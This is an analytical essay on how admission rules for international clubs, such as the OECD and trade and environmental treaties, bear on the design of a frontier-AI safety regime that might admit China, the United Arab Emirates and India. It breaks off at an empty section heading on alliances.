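# How admission rules shape international AI clubs: legitimacy, compliance and reach

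## What an admission rule is and which states an AI safety regime needs

An international club is a group of states that chooses its members and gives them something outsiders do not get. Its admission rule is the criteria for entry and the procedure and vote used to apply them. Such clubs have long set standards for economic policy, nuclear exports and the fight against money laundering, and governments have begun to form similar groups around artificial intelligence.

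Suppose a group of governments agrees safety rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The rules require developers to test new systems for dangerous abilities before release and to report serious incidents. China, the United Arab Emirates and India then ask to join. If the founders turn China away, the rules will not cover the developers closest behind the American leaders. If they require only a signature from China, they may pass sensitive test results to a rival and learn little about what happens in its laboratories. The founders face a milder version of this choice with the Emirates and India, because both matter more as places to build data centres than as homes of leading developers.

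A club is narrower than multilateralism. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) follows the political scientist John Ruggie in defining multilateralism as coordination among three or more states under general principles of conduct. In its full form, it is inclusive and does not discriminate between states. Natorski distinguishes it from "minilateralism", in which a few states deal with a problem among themselves. Plenty of AI governance frameworks are open to many, but he notes that only a few states participate continuously in the most important ones. A small group may well write the first binding safety rules, and its admission rule will then determine which other states they cover.

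### The parts of an admission rule

The criterion is what an applicant must be, possess or do. It means little until the members agree on what evidence will satisfy it. If the criterion is that an applicant's developers test frontier systems before release, its government might sign a declaration that they do, send the text of a law, or accept a peer review, in which experts from other states assess its laws and practice. A declaration is easy to make but proves almost nothing. A peer review that includes visits to laboratories proves a good deal more, but some governments will refuse one because it would reveal information they want to keep secret.

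Evidence of a state's importance needs the same care. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) compares 117 policy documents with a record of where AI suppliers have their headquarters and where production takes place, and finds that the policies often don't match the record. India's policies, for example, name eight elements of the supply chain that concern talent, but Liu and Turobov caution that this does not establish that India holds eight actual positions there. Members who judged an applicant by its national AI strategy would be measuring its ambition rather than its current place in the supply chain.

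Members then vote on the applicant. Under a consensus rule, any member can block admission and use that power to extract concessions unrelated to the club's purpose. Majority voting removes the veto, but an outvoted member may respond by sharing less with a newcomer it distrusts.

The hardest part of an admission rule to design for AI safety is what members gain by joining. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues sort goods by whether one party's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude anyone. A stable climate is a public good because no country uses it up and no one can shut a country out of it. A satellite network is a club good because the operator can refuse service, even though one more user takes nothing from the others. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, like a stable climate. States outside the regime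 also benefit from it, which gives them a reason to leave the burden of safety to others.

A very powerful state may gain so much from safety that it invests in it whatever others do, which would partly solve this free-rider problem. Blomquist and colleagues take this possibility from the economist Mancur Olson, but they add that great powers acting without coordination may speed up the race between them. A club that wants to draw in reluctant states therefore needs benefits it can withhold, such as a vote on the rules, confidential incident reports or easier access to chips. Some benefits are risky to share because, as Blomquist and colleagues also point out, certain safety measures advance AI capabilities or depend on advanced capabilities. A club that gives a new member its safety research may therefore also give away a military advantage.

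The remaining part of an admission rule covers removal. Members can suspend a state that breaks the rules, withdraw some of its benefits or expel it, as long as the accused state cannot veto the decision. Where removal is impossible in practice, members have the most leverage over a state just before it joins and far less afterwards, so they have good reason to demand more evidence before admitting it.

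### Three kinds of test

Under a values test, members ask what kind of state the applicant is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, looks for a commitment to democracy and a market economy. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) want something similar for AI. In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they propose a loose network of democracies that would build data centres together, pool safety research and adopt common standards for reporting incidents. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, and that a clear democratic lead would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety. But they concede that democracies cannot indefinitely stop authoritarian states from developing powerful AI. This is a serious limit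 for a safety regime, because the network's rules would not bind the systems those states eventually build.

A capacity test measures how much an applicant matters to the problem. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, considers whether an applicant can supply the items the group controls. An equivalent test for frontier AI might require a minimum amount of computing power on a state's territory, or a company there that makes an essential machine.

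A commitment test is based on what the applicant has promised to do or what others have shown that it does. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, relies on peer reviews of states' laws and of how well those laws work. A test based on promises can have quite different effects from one based on a demonstrated record.

Real bodies combine the three tests. The OECD also examines an applicant's laws against its own standards, the Nuclear Suppliers Group looks at an applicant's non-proliferation record, and the Financial Action Task Force considers the size of an applicant's financial sector. In practice, the most important feature of such a combination is which test can keep out a state that passes the others.

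### How to judge a rule

Depth is how much a club's rules require members to change what they would otherwise do. A duty to publish a safety policy has little depth if every developer already publishes one, while a duty to halt training until outside evaluators approve has a lot. Reach is the share of the relevant states and activity that follows the rules. It includes adherents, which are states that follow a club's rules without being members, and excludes members that sign the rules but don't follow them.

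A club risks dilution, the weakening of its standards, as its membership grows. Members may soften a written rule so that a newcomer can accept it, which is easy to spot. They may also leave the text unchanged but stop complaining about breaches, which can be harder to see.

A club is legitimate in one sense if its rules deserve obedience, and in another if people believe that they do. It can be legitimate in only one of these senses. For example, a small group of technically expert states might write excellent rules that most of the world regards as an imposition.

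An admission rule can succeed or fail on three outcomes: acceptance, compliance and reach. Acceptance is whether governments and publics, including those outside the club, treat the club's rules as legitimate. Compliance is whether members do what the rules require. Members comply perfectly with rules that demand nothing, so any compliance figure needs to be read alongside a judgement of how much the rules demand. Measuring reach requires knowing which states and which activity the rules need to cover.

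### The states that a frontier-AI regime needs

The United States and China have the most direct control because they host the leading developers and can order tests before release or stop a training run. American companies produced 50 notable AI models in 2025 and Chinese companies produced 30, twice the Chinese figure for 2024, as The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one in quality by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026), a summary by the university's institute for human-centred AI. The writer Dror Poleg charted a database of notable models up to August 2026 and found that the two countries account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train frontier models. The database includes only a selection of models and does not measure everything a country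 can do, but no plausible correction would make a third country comparable to these two.

Chipmaking adds more states to the list. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the most sophisticated chipmaking equipment comes from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States, and the advanced chip factories are in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). These states could deny hardware to a developer that ignored the rules, and the threat is serious at present because chips are scarce. The American think tank CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing power in 2026, and manufacturers need years to add capacity.

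Taiwan is hard to fit into a club of states because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China objects when international bodies treat it as one. A rule that admitted only recognised states would exclude the home of the world's most important chipmaker.

China has some leverage of its own. Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that it possesses about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires. But China is far behind in finished chips. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes a forecast that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

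A third group of governments has leverage over AI because it hosts large data centres. A state can inspect, tax and regulate a building on its own soil more easily than a service that reaches its citizens from abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The American share is still rising, with Epoch's figure for the first half of 2026 at 78%, according to the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% if chips are counted regardless of how powerful they are. The European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

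The Emirates are on the list mainly because of the data centres they plan to build. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* describes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of power, more than London uses on average. The Emirati company G42 leads the project, and its backers include OpenAI and Nvidia. Part of the Emirates' attraction is that data centres can be built quickly there. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that, without any delay from the war with Iran, a large data centre in the Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

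A host government does not automatically control the models that foreign companies train on its territory. Liu and Turobov distinguish between where companies have their headquarters and where they operate. Companies headquartered in Switzerland supply nine elements of the AI supply chain, but only one element has production or operations there; for Vietnam the figures are one and four. Ownership of computing power is even more concentrated than its location, with five American companies holding 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. American law may therefore affect a data centre in Abu Dhabi at least as much as Emirati law does. Inspecting the site would probably require both governments' cooperation.

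Some states matter because hardware passes through them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this discrepancy consistent with large-scale smuggling. The evidence is indirect, and trade statistics also differ for innocent reasons. But Juniewicz separately estimated for Epoch AI that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total computing power through 2025, with wide uncertainty. If the true share is even half that, an export rule that Malaysia does not enforce leaves a serious gap in enforcement.

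Released model weights add many more states to the list. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The hardware need not be exceptional. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly released American model, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The developer's home government can prevent a release, but no government can recall the weights afterwards. The relevant states are then all those with a moderately equipped data centre, which is far too many for a club that runs demanding reviews of its members. A regime may be able to enlist these states only as adherents.

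How much reach a club would lose without China depends on whether one counts computing power or notable models. On Epoch's figures for computing power since 2022, adding China to a club that already included the United States would raise coverage from 72% to about 82%. China also produced 30 of the 80 notable models that came from the two countries in 2025. The model count is more relevant to a safety regime, because a developer with a modest share of the world's chips can still produce a dangerous system.

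The three applicants also fare differently under the three tests. China would fail a test of democracy and pass any serious test of capacity, and its result on a commitment test would depend on how much access its laboratories gave to foreign experts. The Emirates would also fail on democracy, and their capacity is vulnerable to war. Iran struck two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and in the financial model that Phillips-Robins and colleagues built, a long war moves the country from first to sixth among ten potential data-centre sites. India is a democracy, but most of its capacity has yet to be built. One company needed six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100-megawatt data centre, whereas OpenAI powered up the 147-megawatt first phase of a site in Texas in thirteen months. A capacity test based on 2026 figures might well exclude India, yet in the same model it would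 rise from fifth place to second if its builders could finish a year sooner.

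## Why strict standards and wide membership conflict

Governments that write a common rule usually disagree about how strict it should be. The rule tends to be weaker if the reluctant ones take part, but it covers less of the problem if they stay outside. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) proposed reducing this conflict by admitting states in a particular order. A few states that want strict rules found the organisation, then admit the others one after another according to how strict a rule each prefers. Downs and colleagues argue that an organisation built this way can reach deeper cooperation than it otherwise would.

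### Admitting the keenest states first

The model by Downs and colleagues ranks states from the strictest preference to the laxest. Gilligan, in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. Members must all adopt the same limit, and each votes for whichever proposal is closer to the limit it prefers. Under simple majority voting, the limit preferred by the median member defeats any alternative. If all eleven states join, that member is the sixth-strictest. If only the five strictest join, it is the third-strictest, and the limit is much tighter. Downs and colleagues instead require a two-thirds majority, which makes the order of admission matter more.

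Suppose five states prefer standards of 80, 70, 60, 30 and 10 on a scale of strictness where 0 means no rule. If they found a club together and decide by majority, they settle at 60, the median preference. The states at 80 and 70 want a stricter standard, but the other three outvote them. If only the first three states found the club, the median preference is 70, and that becomes the standard.

The founders can keep their stricter standard only while at least one of the other two states stays out. Admitting the fourth state changes nothing, because a vote to lower the standard splits two against two. Once the fifth joins, the states at 60, 30 and 10 form a majority and lower the standard to 60.

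Under a two-thirds rule, lowering the standard in a club of five takes four votes, and only three members want it lower, so it stays at 70. Had all five founded the club under the same rule, the state that prefers a standard of 30 would have held the deciding fourth vote. That state prefers anything below 60 to no rule, so the standard would have ended up between 30 and just under 60, depending on who made the first proposal. When states are admitted in sequence, the standard is already strict by the time the reluctant ones join, and the two-thirds rule then protects it.

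The standard of 70 is even harder to lower under consensus, because any change needs all five votes and the states at 80 and 70 will refuse. But the state at 10 can also block an increase. If a serious accident persuaded the other four members that the standard should be 90, they could adopt it under the two-thirds rule but not under consensus. Consensus also works badly for a wide founding group. If the five states had no standard yet, the state at 10 would veto any standard above 20, because it would rather have none.

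| How the five states build the club | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five found it together | 60 | 30 to just under 60 | 10 to 20 |
| The first three set a standard of 70, then the other two join | 60 | 70 | 70 |

Downs and colleagues argue that large organisations that started small tend to become deeper than those that started with many members, and they evaluate this argument with data from the history of the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The European case fits well. Six states formed the European Community, partly because others in western Europe were unwilling to integrate as far, and integration then deepened as more countries joined. But from the history of one organisation, we cannot separate the effect of the order of admission from that of everything else that drew European governments together. The environmental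 agreements raise a different problem, because the states that negotiate a treaty choose its initial size. They may start small when they already expect to tighten the rules later, in which case their ambition, rather than the small start, would explain the strict rules that follow.

Counting members can also mislead, because a few states can account for most of the activity that matters. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members. According to Gilligan, those members consumed 82% of the world's CFCs, the main chemicals concerned.

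### When members may take on different obligations

This model produces a conflict because it assumes that every member must follow the same rule. Gilligan replied in 2004 that many treaties do not require this. The Montreal Protocol left the United States, Japan and Canada with different levels of ozone-destroying chemicals, and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases set different limits for its members.

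An identical rule also allows the strictest members to relax. Suppose that without a club, each of the three founders in the example would follow the standard it prefers. A common standard of 70 makes the state at 60 stricter by ten points and lets the state at 80 relax by ten, so their combined strictness stays at 210. If the founders instead keep their own standards and the reluctant states agree to move from 30 to 45 and from 10 to 25, the total rises and no founder relaxes its standard. Relaxing the founders' obligations would not attract the reluctant states, which want latitude for themselves and would prefer everyone else to be strict.

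Gilligan built a formal model on this idea. Each state *i* chooses an amount of pollution, *x*ᵢ. It wants its own pollution to be *z*ᵢ and everyone else's to be zero, so its loss is (*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² plus the sum of the squares of the other states' pollution. A randomly chosen state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a pollution limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining goes to another round, possibly with a new proposer. Once a treaty is in force, members punish cheating by returning to their preferred pollution for a fixed number of periods. The proposer therefore offers each state just enough to make it sign, or a little more if it would otherwise cheat.

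In Gilligan's numerical example, four states would each emit 1 unit if left alone and a fifth would emit 2.

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty among the four | Treaty among all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that proposes the treaty | 1 | 0.465 | 0.514 |
| Each of the three other light polluters | 1 | 0.333 | 0.11 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| World total | 6 | 3.465 | 2.182 |

The heavy polluter cuts its emissions by only a third when it joins. But the other states benefit from that cut and will accept tighter limits on themselves in return. Each of their cuts also benefits the other signatories, so the proposer can ask for still more. The proposer keeps a little of the gain by loosening its own limit. Gilligan proves that, in this model, adding a state never loosens the limits on any existing member except the proposer.

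The proof assumes that a single refusal blocks the treaty, so no state can stay out and benefit from the others' restraint. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation. The heavy polluter would be better off outside a treaty among the other four, with a loss of 0.549 compared with 0.739 inside. It signs only because a refusal would leave everyone without a treaty for another round. Real treaties usually enter into force once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a reluctant state may hope that the treaty will take effect without it.

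For some tasks, members cannot have different obligations. Countries that share a currency have one money supply, and a customs union needs a common tariff on goods from outside. When the European Community introduced its common tariff, some members had to raise their duties on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated. Gilligan expects wide membership and strict standards to conflict in cases like these, and European governments argued over which countries should join the monetary union first.

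Tailoring obligations to each member also has costs. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, analyse a founder that must compensate other states for complying. If it offers everyone the same terms, they have to satisfy the most reluctant state, so all the others receive more than they needed. Separate deals avoid overpaying but require a negotiation with each state. Suppose three states need payments of 1, 2 and 10, and each negotiation costs the founder another 10. Identical terms need only one negotiation and cost 40 in total, while three separate deals cost 43. The cheapest way to include all three is to offer 2 to everyone and negotiate a supplement of 8 for the last state, which costs 34, compared with 14 if that state is left out.

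Thompson and Verdier conclude that founders will exclude the most states when negotiations are expensive and the cost of compliance varies widely. They also expect the rules that apply equally to everyone to be shallow and separate deals to supply most of the depth. This seriously qualifies Gilligan's result. A club can admit a reluctant state without weakening the standard for the others, but somebody has to negotiate the special terms and may have to pay for them.

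### What happened as the GATT and the WTO grew

Gilligan's argument concerns a treaty when states create it, and comparisons of agreements at their founding mostly support it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) reports that studies by Thomas Bernauer and co-authors and by Jonathan Slapin and Julia Gray found little sign that agreements with more members were shallower. A club may still weaken as it adds members later. Bearce and colleagues looked for this in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and in the World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995. The GATT is a demanding test because its founders invited a wide range of states and admitted some very protectionist ones, such as India.

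The researchers used a gravity model, a standard statistical method that estimates trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Their main analysis covered 681,086 yearly import flows from 1948 to 2012. They estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT or the WTO, controlling for lasting features of each pair and for anything that affected a country's total imports or exports in a given year. They then examined whether this benefit shrank as the number of members rose.

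The trade benefit of shared membership shrank as the GATT and the WTO grew. When the GATT had ten members, shared membership was associated with about 20% more trade. By around 1964, when it had roughly 60 members, the benefit was no longer distinguishable from zero. The WTO's benefit was about 48% in 1995, when it had 98 members by the researchers' count, but was no longer statistically significant in 2005, when it had about 148. Smaller preferential trade agreements were associated with about 50% more trade on average.

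The WTO result held under both of the other methods that Bearce and colleagues tried, but the GATT result was less stable. Under a stricter method that also counted pairs of countries with little or no trade, the GATT had no detectable benefit at any size. Under a more generous method, the benefit fell as the GATT grew but never disappeared.

Bearce and colleagues attribute the decline to consensus decision-making. A country that lost a dispute under the GATT could block the ruling against it, and they cite research finding that only two-fifths of rulings for the complaining side led to full compliance. WTO members abolished that veto but kept consensus for most other decisions. The Doha round of negotiations ended without agreement after 14 years. Any member could also block the appointment of appeal judges, and the United States did so until only one judge remained in December 2019.

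These statistics do not prove that consensus was to blame, because no comparable trade body grew as large under majority voting. Late joiners may have had less to gain from membership than the founders did. The dispute over appeal judges is also evidence against the idea that reluctant newcomers are the main danger to a club, because the United States helped found both institutions and no admission rule would have kept it out.

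The GATT also provides an exception to the pattern. Its members created the WTO when GATT membership was near its peak, adding a new agreement on services and stronger procedures for disputes. Bearce and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the United States and the European Community, which together could force the negotiations to a conclusion. A wide club may be able to deepen its rules when its most powerful members agree on what they want.

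### When to keep membership small

How wide a club should be depends partly on the problem its members are trying to solve. One of the three conjectures about membership in Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal's *The Rational Design of International Institutions* is that states restrict membership more when members have strong incentives to cheat. If two states keep an agreement and a third breaks it, the two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish the third, so they might do better without the third as a member. Restricting benefits to members would also give states a reason to pay their share of the costs.

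The second conjecture is that states restrict membership more when they are unsure what other states really want. The third is that membership widens when the main dispute is over who gets what, because including more states creates more ways to balance one member's losses with gains elsewhere.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *Rational Design*, then compared these conjectures with the findings of eight case studies. The conjecture about cheating failed in all three studies that addressed it. In a study of pollution, Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found that excluding a state does not help when that state causes the problem. If German factories poison a river that flows into the Netherlands, a treaty without Germany does nothing for the Dutch. States also rarely expel one another from international bodies, so the threat of expulsion does little to make members comply.

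The studies found no significant evidence against the other two conjectures. James Morrow's study of treaties on prisoners of war supported wide membership, but for a reason that Koremenos and colleagues had not expected. By joining, states showed that they accepted a particular set of rules, which settled the dispute about whose rules to follow. The evidence is modest because only two or three studies dealt with each conjecture, and their authors chose which conjectures to address. The failure of the first conjecture is more instructive for AI, because a state that hosts a leading developer is in much the same position as Germany on that river.

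### Entry conditions as a screen

Some of the support for the second conjecture came from Andrew Kydd's study of NATO enlargement. Kydd argued that demanding entry conditions can screen out states that do not intend to comply. Members learn more about a state's intentions when it meets a demanding condition than when it only promises to comply, provided that the condition is harder for an insincere state to meet than for a sincere one.

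Suppose membership of an AI club is worth 10 to any applicant, and the club requires applicants to open their laboratories to foreign inspectors. For a state whose developers already follow the rules, inspection is a burden of 4, mostly in staff time and lost secrecy. For a state hiding a dangerous project, the burden is 12, because it would have to abandon the project or risk discovery. Only the first state applies. An entrance fee could not separate them, because both would pay any fee below 10 and neither would pay more than 10.

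The screen stops working if membership becomes too attractive. When membership is worth 15, the state with the hidden project will also accept inspection. Inspectors may still find the project, or the state may give it up, but members can no longer tell from an application which kind of state they are dealing with. Founders who add generous benefits to bring in reluctant states therefore need tougher conditions as well.

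A demanding entry condition can also keep out states that intend to comply. A poor but sincere government may lack the engineers to prepare for an inspection, so its cost is also 12. The club could pay for training, which would help such a state far more than one whose main cost is the loss of a secret project. An entry condition also reveals only what a government intends when it joins, and a later government may take a different view.

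Koremenos and colleagues report Kydd's finding that an alliance's entry criteria also affect how far outside states trust it. NATO's expansion alarmed Russia, but Russia had less reason to worry if the criteria kept out states with aggressive aims. China might likewise feel less threatened by an AI club whose published safety conditions it could meet than by one that excluded it by name.

### Where frontier AI fits the models and where it does not

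Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, like the clean water in Gilligan's model, and it makes sense for many members to have different obligations. A state with no frontier developer could inspect its data centres and report suspicious chip shipments, while the United States and China commit to testing models and halting dangerous training. The first state's lighter duties would not require the other two to relax theirs.

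It is much harder to give the United States and China different obligations from each other. In Gilligan's model, the amount a state would like to pollute does not depend on what its neighbours do. But AI developers compete, and a government that fears losing its lead will be less willing to delay its own companies if its rival's face a weaker rule. The two countries may need nearly identical rules, which would bring back the conflict between strict standards and wide membership that Gilligan removed.

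His model also adds up harm across states, so a large cut in one place can make up for a small one elsewhere. This works well for CFCs but poorly for some AI risks, because if one developer releases an AI model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon, thorough testing by all the others does not make up for it. A weak obligation for one leading state is still better than none, but its value depends on whether it is strong enough to prevent the worst outcomes.

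Punishing cheats is also difficult, because Gilligan assumes that members notice when one of them cheats. Traders complain about illegal tariffs because they have to pay them, but a laboratory can skip a safety test without anyone outside knowing. Entry conditions therefore matter more for AI than for trade, and conditions that give members continuing access to laboratories are preferable to those that a state can satisfy just once.

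Starting with the keenest states has a further problem when two countries dominate the field, as they do in frontier AI. The worked example gives its five states equal weight. But an AI club of the three keenest states might well include neither the United States nor China, and it could then adopt a standard of 70, or even 100, with very little effect on the most dangerous systems. The keenest governments would do better to follow the Montreal Protocol and judge their founding group by the share of the activity it covers.

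The assumption that fits AI worst is that the founders can wait for others to join. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Community in 1973, sixteen years after the original six signed the Treaty of Rome. Both sides lost some trade during the delay, but the tariffs between them put no one in danger. An AI developer outside a safety club can endanger the members for as long as it stays outside. During the wait, the outsider can also grow stronger and less willing to accept the club's terms. This is a real prospect with China, whose best models are already close behind the American ones.

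Invented figures show how quickly the risk from waiting for China to join can add up. Suppose a club without China adopts a stricter standard than it could have agreed on with China as a member, and this lowers the yearly risk of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, but leaving Chinese developers outside any agreement raises it by two points. Each year of waiting then cancels the benefit of four years under the stricter standard. If China joins after five years, the standard would have to last another fifteen to offset the added risk. Frontier AI is likely to change so much in that time that a rule written at the start would be obsolete.

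Nobody knows the true figures, and waiting could be the better choice if a weak first agreement proved very hard to tighten. But the calculation depends heavily on the applicant. Most of India's planned data centres do not exist yet, so its absence adds little risk for now, and the club can settle its standard before the chips arrive. Much the same is true of the Emirates. China, however, already has developers at the frontier, and their most capable systems are not covered by the rules while it remains outside.

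## Testing for shared values: accession to the OECD

The OECD's members compare their economic policies, review one another's laws and turn what they agree on into common standards. The organisation started with 20 members in 1961 and now has 38, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. To join, a country must persuade every member that it shares their commitment to democracy and open markets (a values test) and bring its laws and policies into line with OECD standards (a commitment test).

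### What the members look for

The criteria date from 2004, when the OECD had 30 members and 16 other countries had shown interest in joining. A working group of ambassadors under Japan's Seiichiro Noboru had to decide how to choose among them. Noboru's *A Strategy for Enlargement and Outreach* (2004) set out four criteria that the OECD still uses: "like-mindedness", "significant player", "mutual benefit" and "global considerations".

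Like-minded countries broadly share the members' values. A significant player is a country whose policies have a real effect on the members' economies, or that can contribute to the work of all the main committees. Mutual benefit means that both the OECD and the newcomer should gain from the accession. Global considerations concern the balance of the membership, including its spread across regions.

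Like-mindedness proved hard to define. The ambassadors agreed on two measures, a market economy and democratic principles. Others, such as income per head, human rights and development aid, had only partial support. Noboru left the definition open and hoped that the Council, the OECD's governing body, would make it more precise as cases came up. The "significant player" criterion tests capacity, but Noboru wrote that it did not take precedence over like-mindedness, so a country's importance alone should not get it in.

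The members later agreed on what evidence to consider, in the OECD's *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017). The Secretary-General reports on whether an applicant has, for example, moved towards joining the OECD's anti-bribery convention, taken part in its committees and completed at least one peer review. To assess values, the report uses published indicators such as Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index. None of these has a pass mark, and the members decide by their own judgement. A government can therefore compare itself with the members but cannot tell from this whether they will admit it.

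### The steps of an accession

The Council, where every member has a seat, first decides unanimously whether to open talks. The foreign ministry of Bulgaria, a candidate that has been through this stage, says the decision depends on political consensus as well as the candidate's readiness. Noboru considered this decision the most critical step because the later stages are mainly technical.

The Council then adopts a roadmap that lists the terms of accession and the reviews to come. When the Council opened talks with six countries in 2022, it asked each to confirm first that it accepted the OECD's vision and values. The OECD's *Resolution of the Council on the Opening of Accession Discussions* (2022) names these values as individual liberty, democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open market economies.

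More than 20 committees then examine whether the candidate is willing and able to apply the OECD's legal instruments, and how its policies compare with best practice. Romania must satisfy 25 committees and adopt more than 270 instruments, according to Romania Insider's *Romania closer to OECD accession after 18th approval*. A single review can take many months. For the review of Indonesia's trade policy, OECD staff made a fact-finding visit in July 2026 and held talks on export credits in October, and the government is preparing for a committee meeting in April 2027, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Indonesia Advances OECD Accession to Boost National Competitiveness* (2026).

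The committees recommend changes to the candidate's laws and practices, and each sends the Council a formal opinion at the end of its review. There is no deadline, so the pace depends largely on how quickly the candidate makes the changes. The 2022 resolution requires candidates to pass all the necessary laws before the process ends and to pay for it.

Finally, the Council decides whether to invite the candidate to join, which again requires a unanimous vote. Members can add conditions "of a more political nature" to the technical ones, according to *Accession to the OECD*, a guide from the employers' group Business at OECD. A country can satisfy every committee and still fail because one government objects. Stopping an accession early also takes consensus under the 2022 resolution, so a country with one firm supporter on the Council can remain a candidate indefinitely.

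### Colombia's accession

The Council opened talks with Colombia and Latvia on the same day in May 2013 and adopted their roadmaps less than a month apart. Latvia joined after three years, while Colombia took almost seven. The next two candidates, Lithuania and Costa Rica, also started together, in April 2015. Lithuania joined after three years and Costa Rica after six. These dates come from the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*.

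Latvia and Lithuania had a head start because they had belonged to the European Union since 2004 and had already adopted many of its rules. Colombia and Costa Rica had more to change. Both were formal allies of the United States, the OECD's most powerful member, under the Rio Treaty of 1947, but they still waited a long time.

Colombia became a member in April 2020 with some of the work unfinished. Its accession agreement required it to keep reporting to certain committees on how it was carrying out OECD standards and the committees' recommendations from the talks. The Secretary-General published summaries of its progress in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The committee on employment and labour also has a separate report on Colombia for each of those years, and the OECD lists no such committee reports for the other recent entrants. Members were probably least sure that Colombia would follow through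 on labour policy.

Latvia's public reporting ended with a single summary in 2018, while Colombia's longer series of reports shows that members kept checking on Colombia after it joined. But a committee that finds slow progress in a member country can do little except publish the finding. Before the country joined, the committee could have withheld its opinion and delayed the accession.

### Russia's candidacy

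Russia came closer to membership than its political system would suggest. Noboru's 2004 report recorded that the OECD and Russia already regarded Russian membership as a "shared ultimate aim". In May 2007 the Council opened talks with Russia, Chile, Estonia, Israel and Slovenia, and it gave all five a roadmap. The other four joined in 2010.

In 2014, the OECD Council put Russia's accession talks on hold in response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The talks never resumed, and the OECD ended the process after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion.

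The members had evidently been willing to interpret like-mindedness loosely for a country as important as Russia. They may have hoped that the reviews would change it, and Noboru had argued that values tend to converge as countries learn from one another in the committees. If so, seven years of talks did not change Russia enough. The prospect of joining also did not prevent the invasion of 2014, although it would be unreasonable to expect membership of an economic club to outweigh a government's territorial ambitions.

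### The present candidates

| Country | Talks opened | Roadmap adopted | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | May 2013 | October 2013 | Joined July 2016 |
| Colombia | May 2013 | September 2013 | Joined April 2020 |
| Lithuania | April 2015 | July 2015 | Joined July 2018 |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | July 2015 | Joined May 2021 |
| Brazil, Bulgaria, Croatia, Peru | January 2022 | June 2022 | Candidates |
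| Romania | January 2022 | June 2022 | 18 of 25 committee opinions by January 2026 |
| Argentina | January 2022 | March 2024 | Candidate |
| Indonesia | February 2024 | March 2024 | Candidate, aims to join by 2028 |
| Thailand | June 2024 | July 2024 | Candidate |

Brazil has now been a candidate for longer than Latvia's whole accession took. Ukraine is at an earlier stage. The Council recognised it as a "prospective member" in October 2022 and asked for a preliminary dialogue before it would consider opening talks, according to the OECD's *Statement by the Secretary-General* (2022).

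Indonesia hopes to be one of the fastest countries to join the OECD. In November, *Indonesia nears OECD accession as progress reaches 80%* (Ghifari, 2026) reported that its bid was approaching completion. The 80% figure may not measure progress on the whole bid, because a day earlier *RI Kejar Target Jadi Anggota OECD Pada 2028, Airlangga Beberkan Progresnya* (Almira, 2026) had given it as the share of Indonesia's environmental policies that matched OECD instruments. Indonesia has started reviews in 25 areas (Antara News, *Indonesia advances reviews across 25 policy areas in bid to join OECD*, 2026), but starting a review is much easier than obtaining a committee's opinion. Even a country that finished 80% of its reviews could spend years on the rest, because the hardest reforms tend to come last.

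If all eight current candidates joined, the OECD would have 46 members. In 2004 the ambassadors worked with a limit of 40 to 45, beyond which the secretariat doubted that existing working methods would be adequate. By 2017 members could envisage 50. They worried about dilution from the start, and Noboru warned that admitting significant players might weaken common values and slow rule-making. Members have resisted letting newcomers opt out of particular standards, for fear that this would undermine consensus. The OECD has therefore been reluctant to use the varied obligations that Gilligan recommends for reconciling wide membership with strict rules.

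### Alliances and admission

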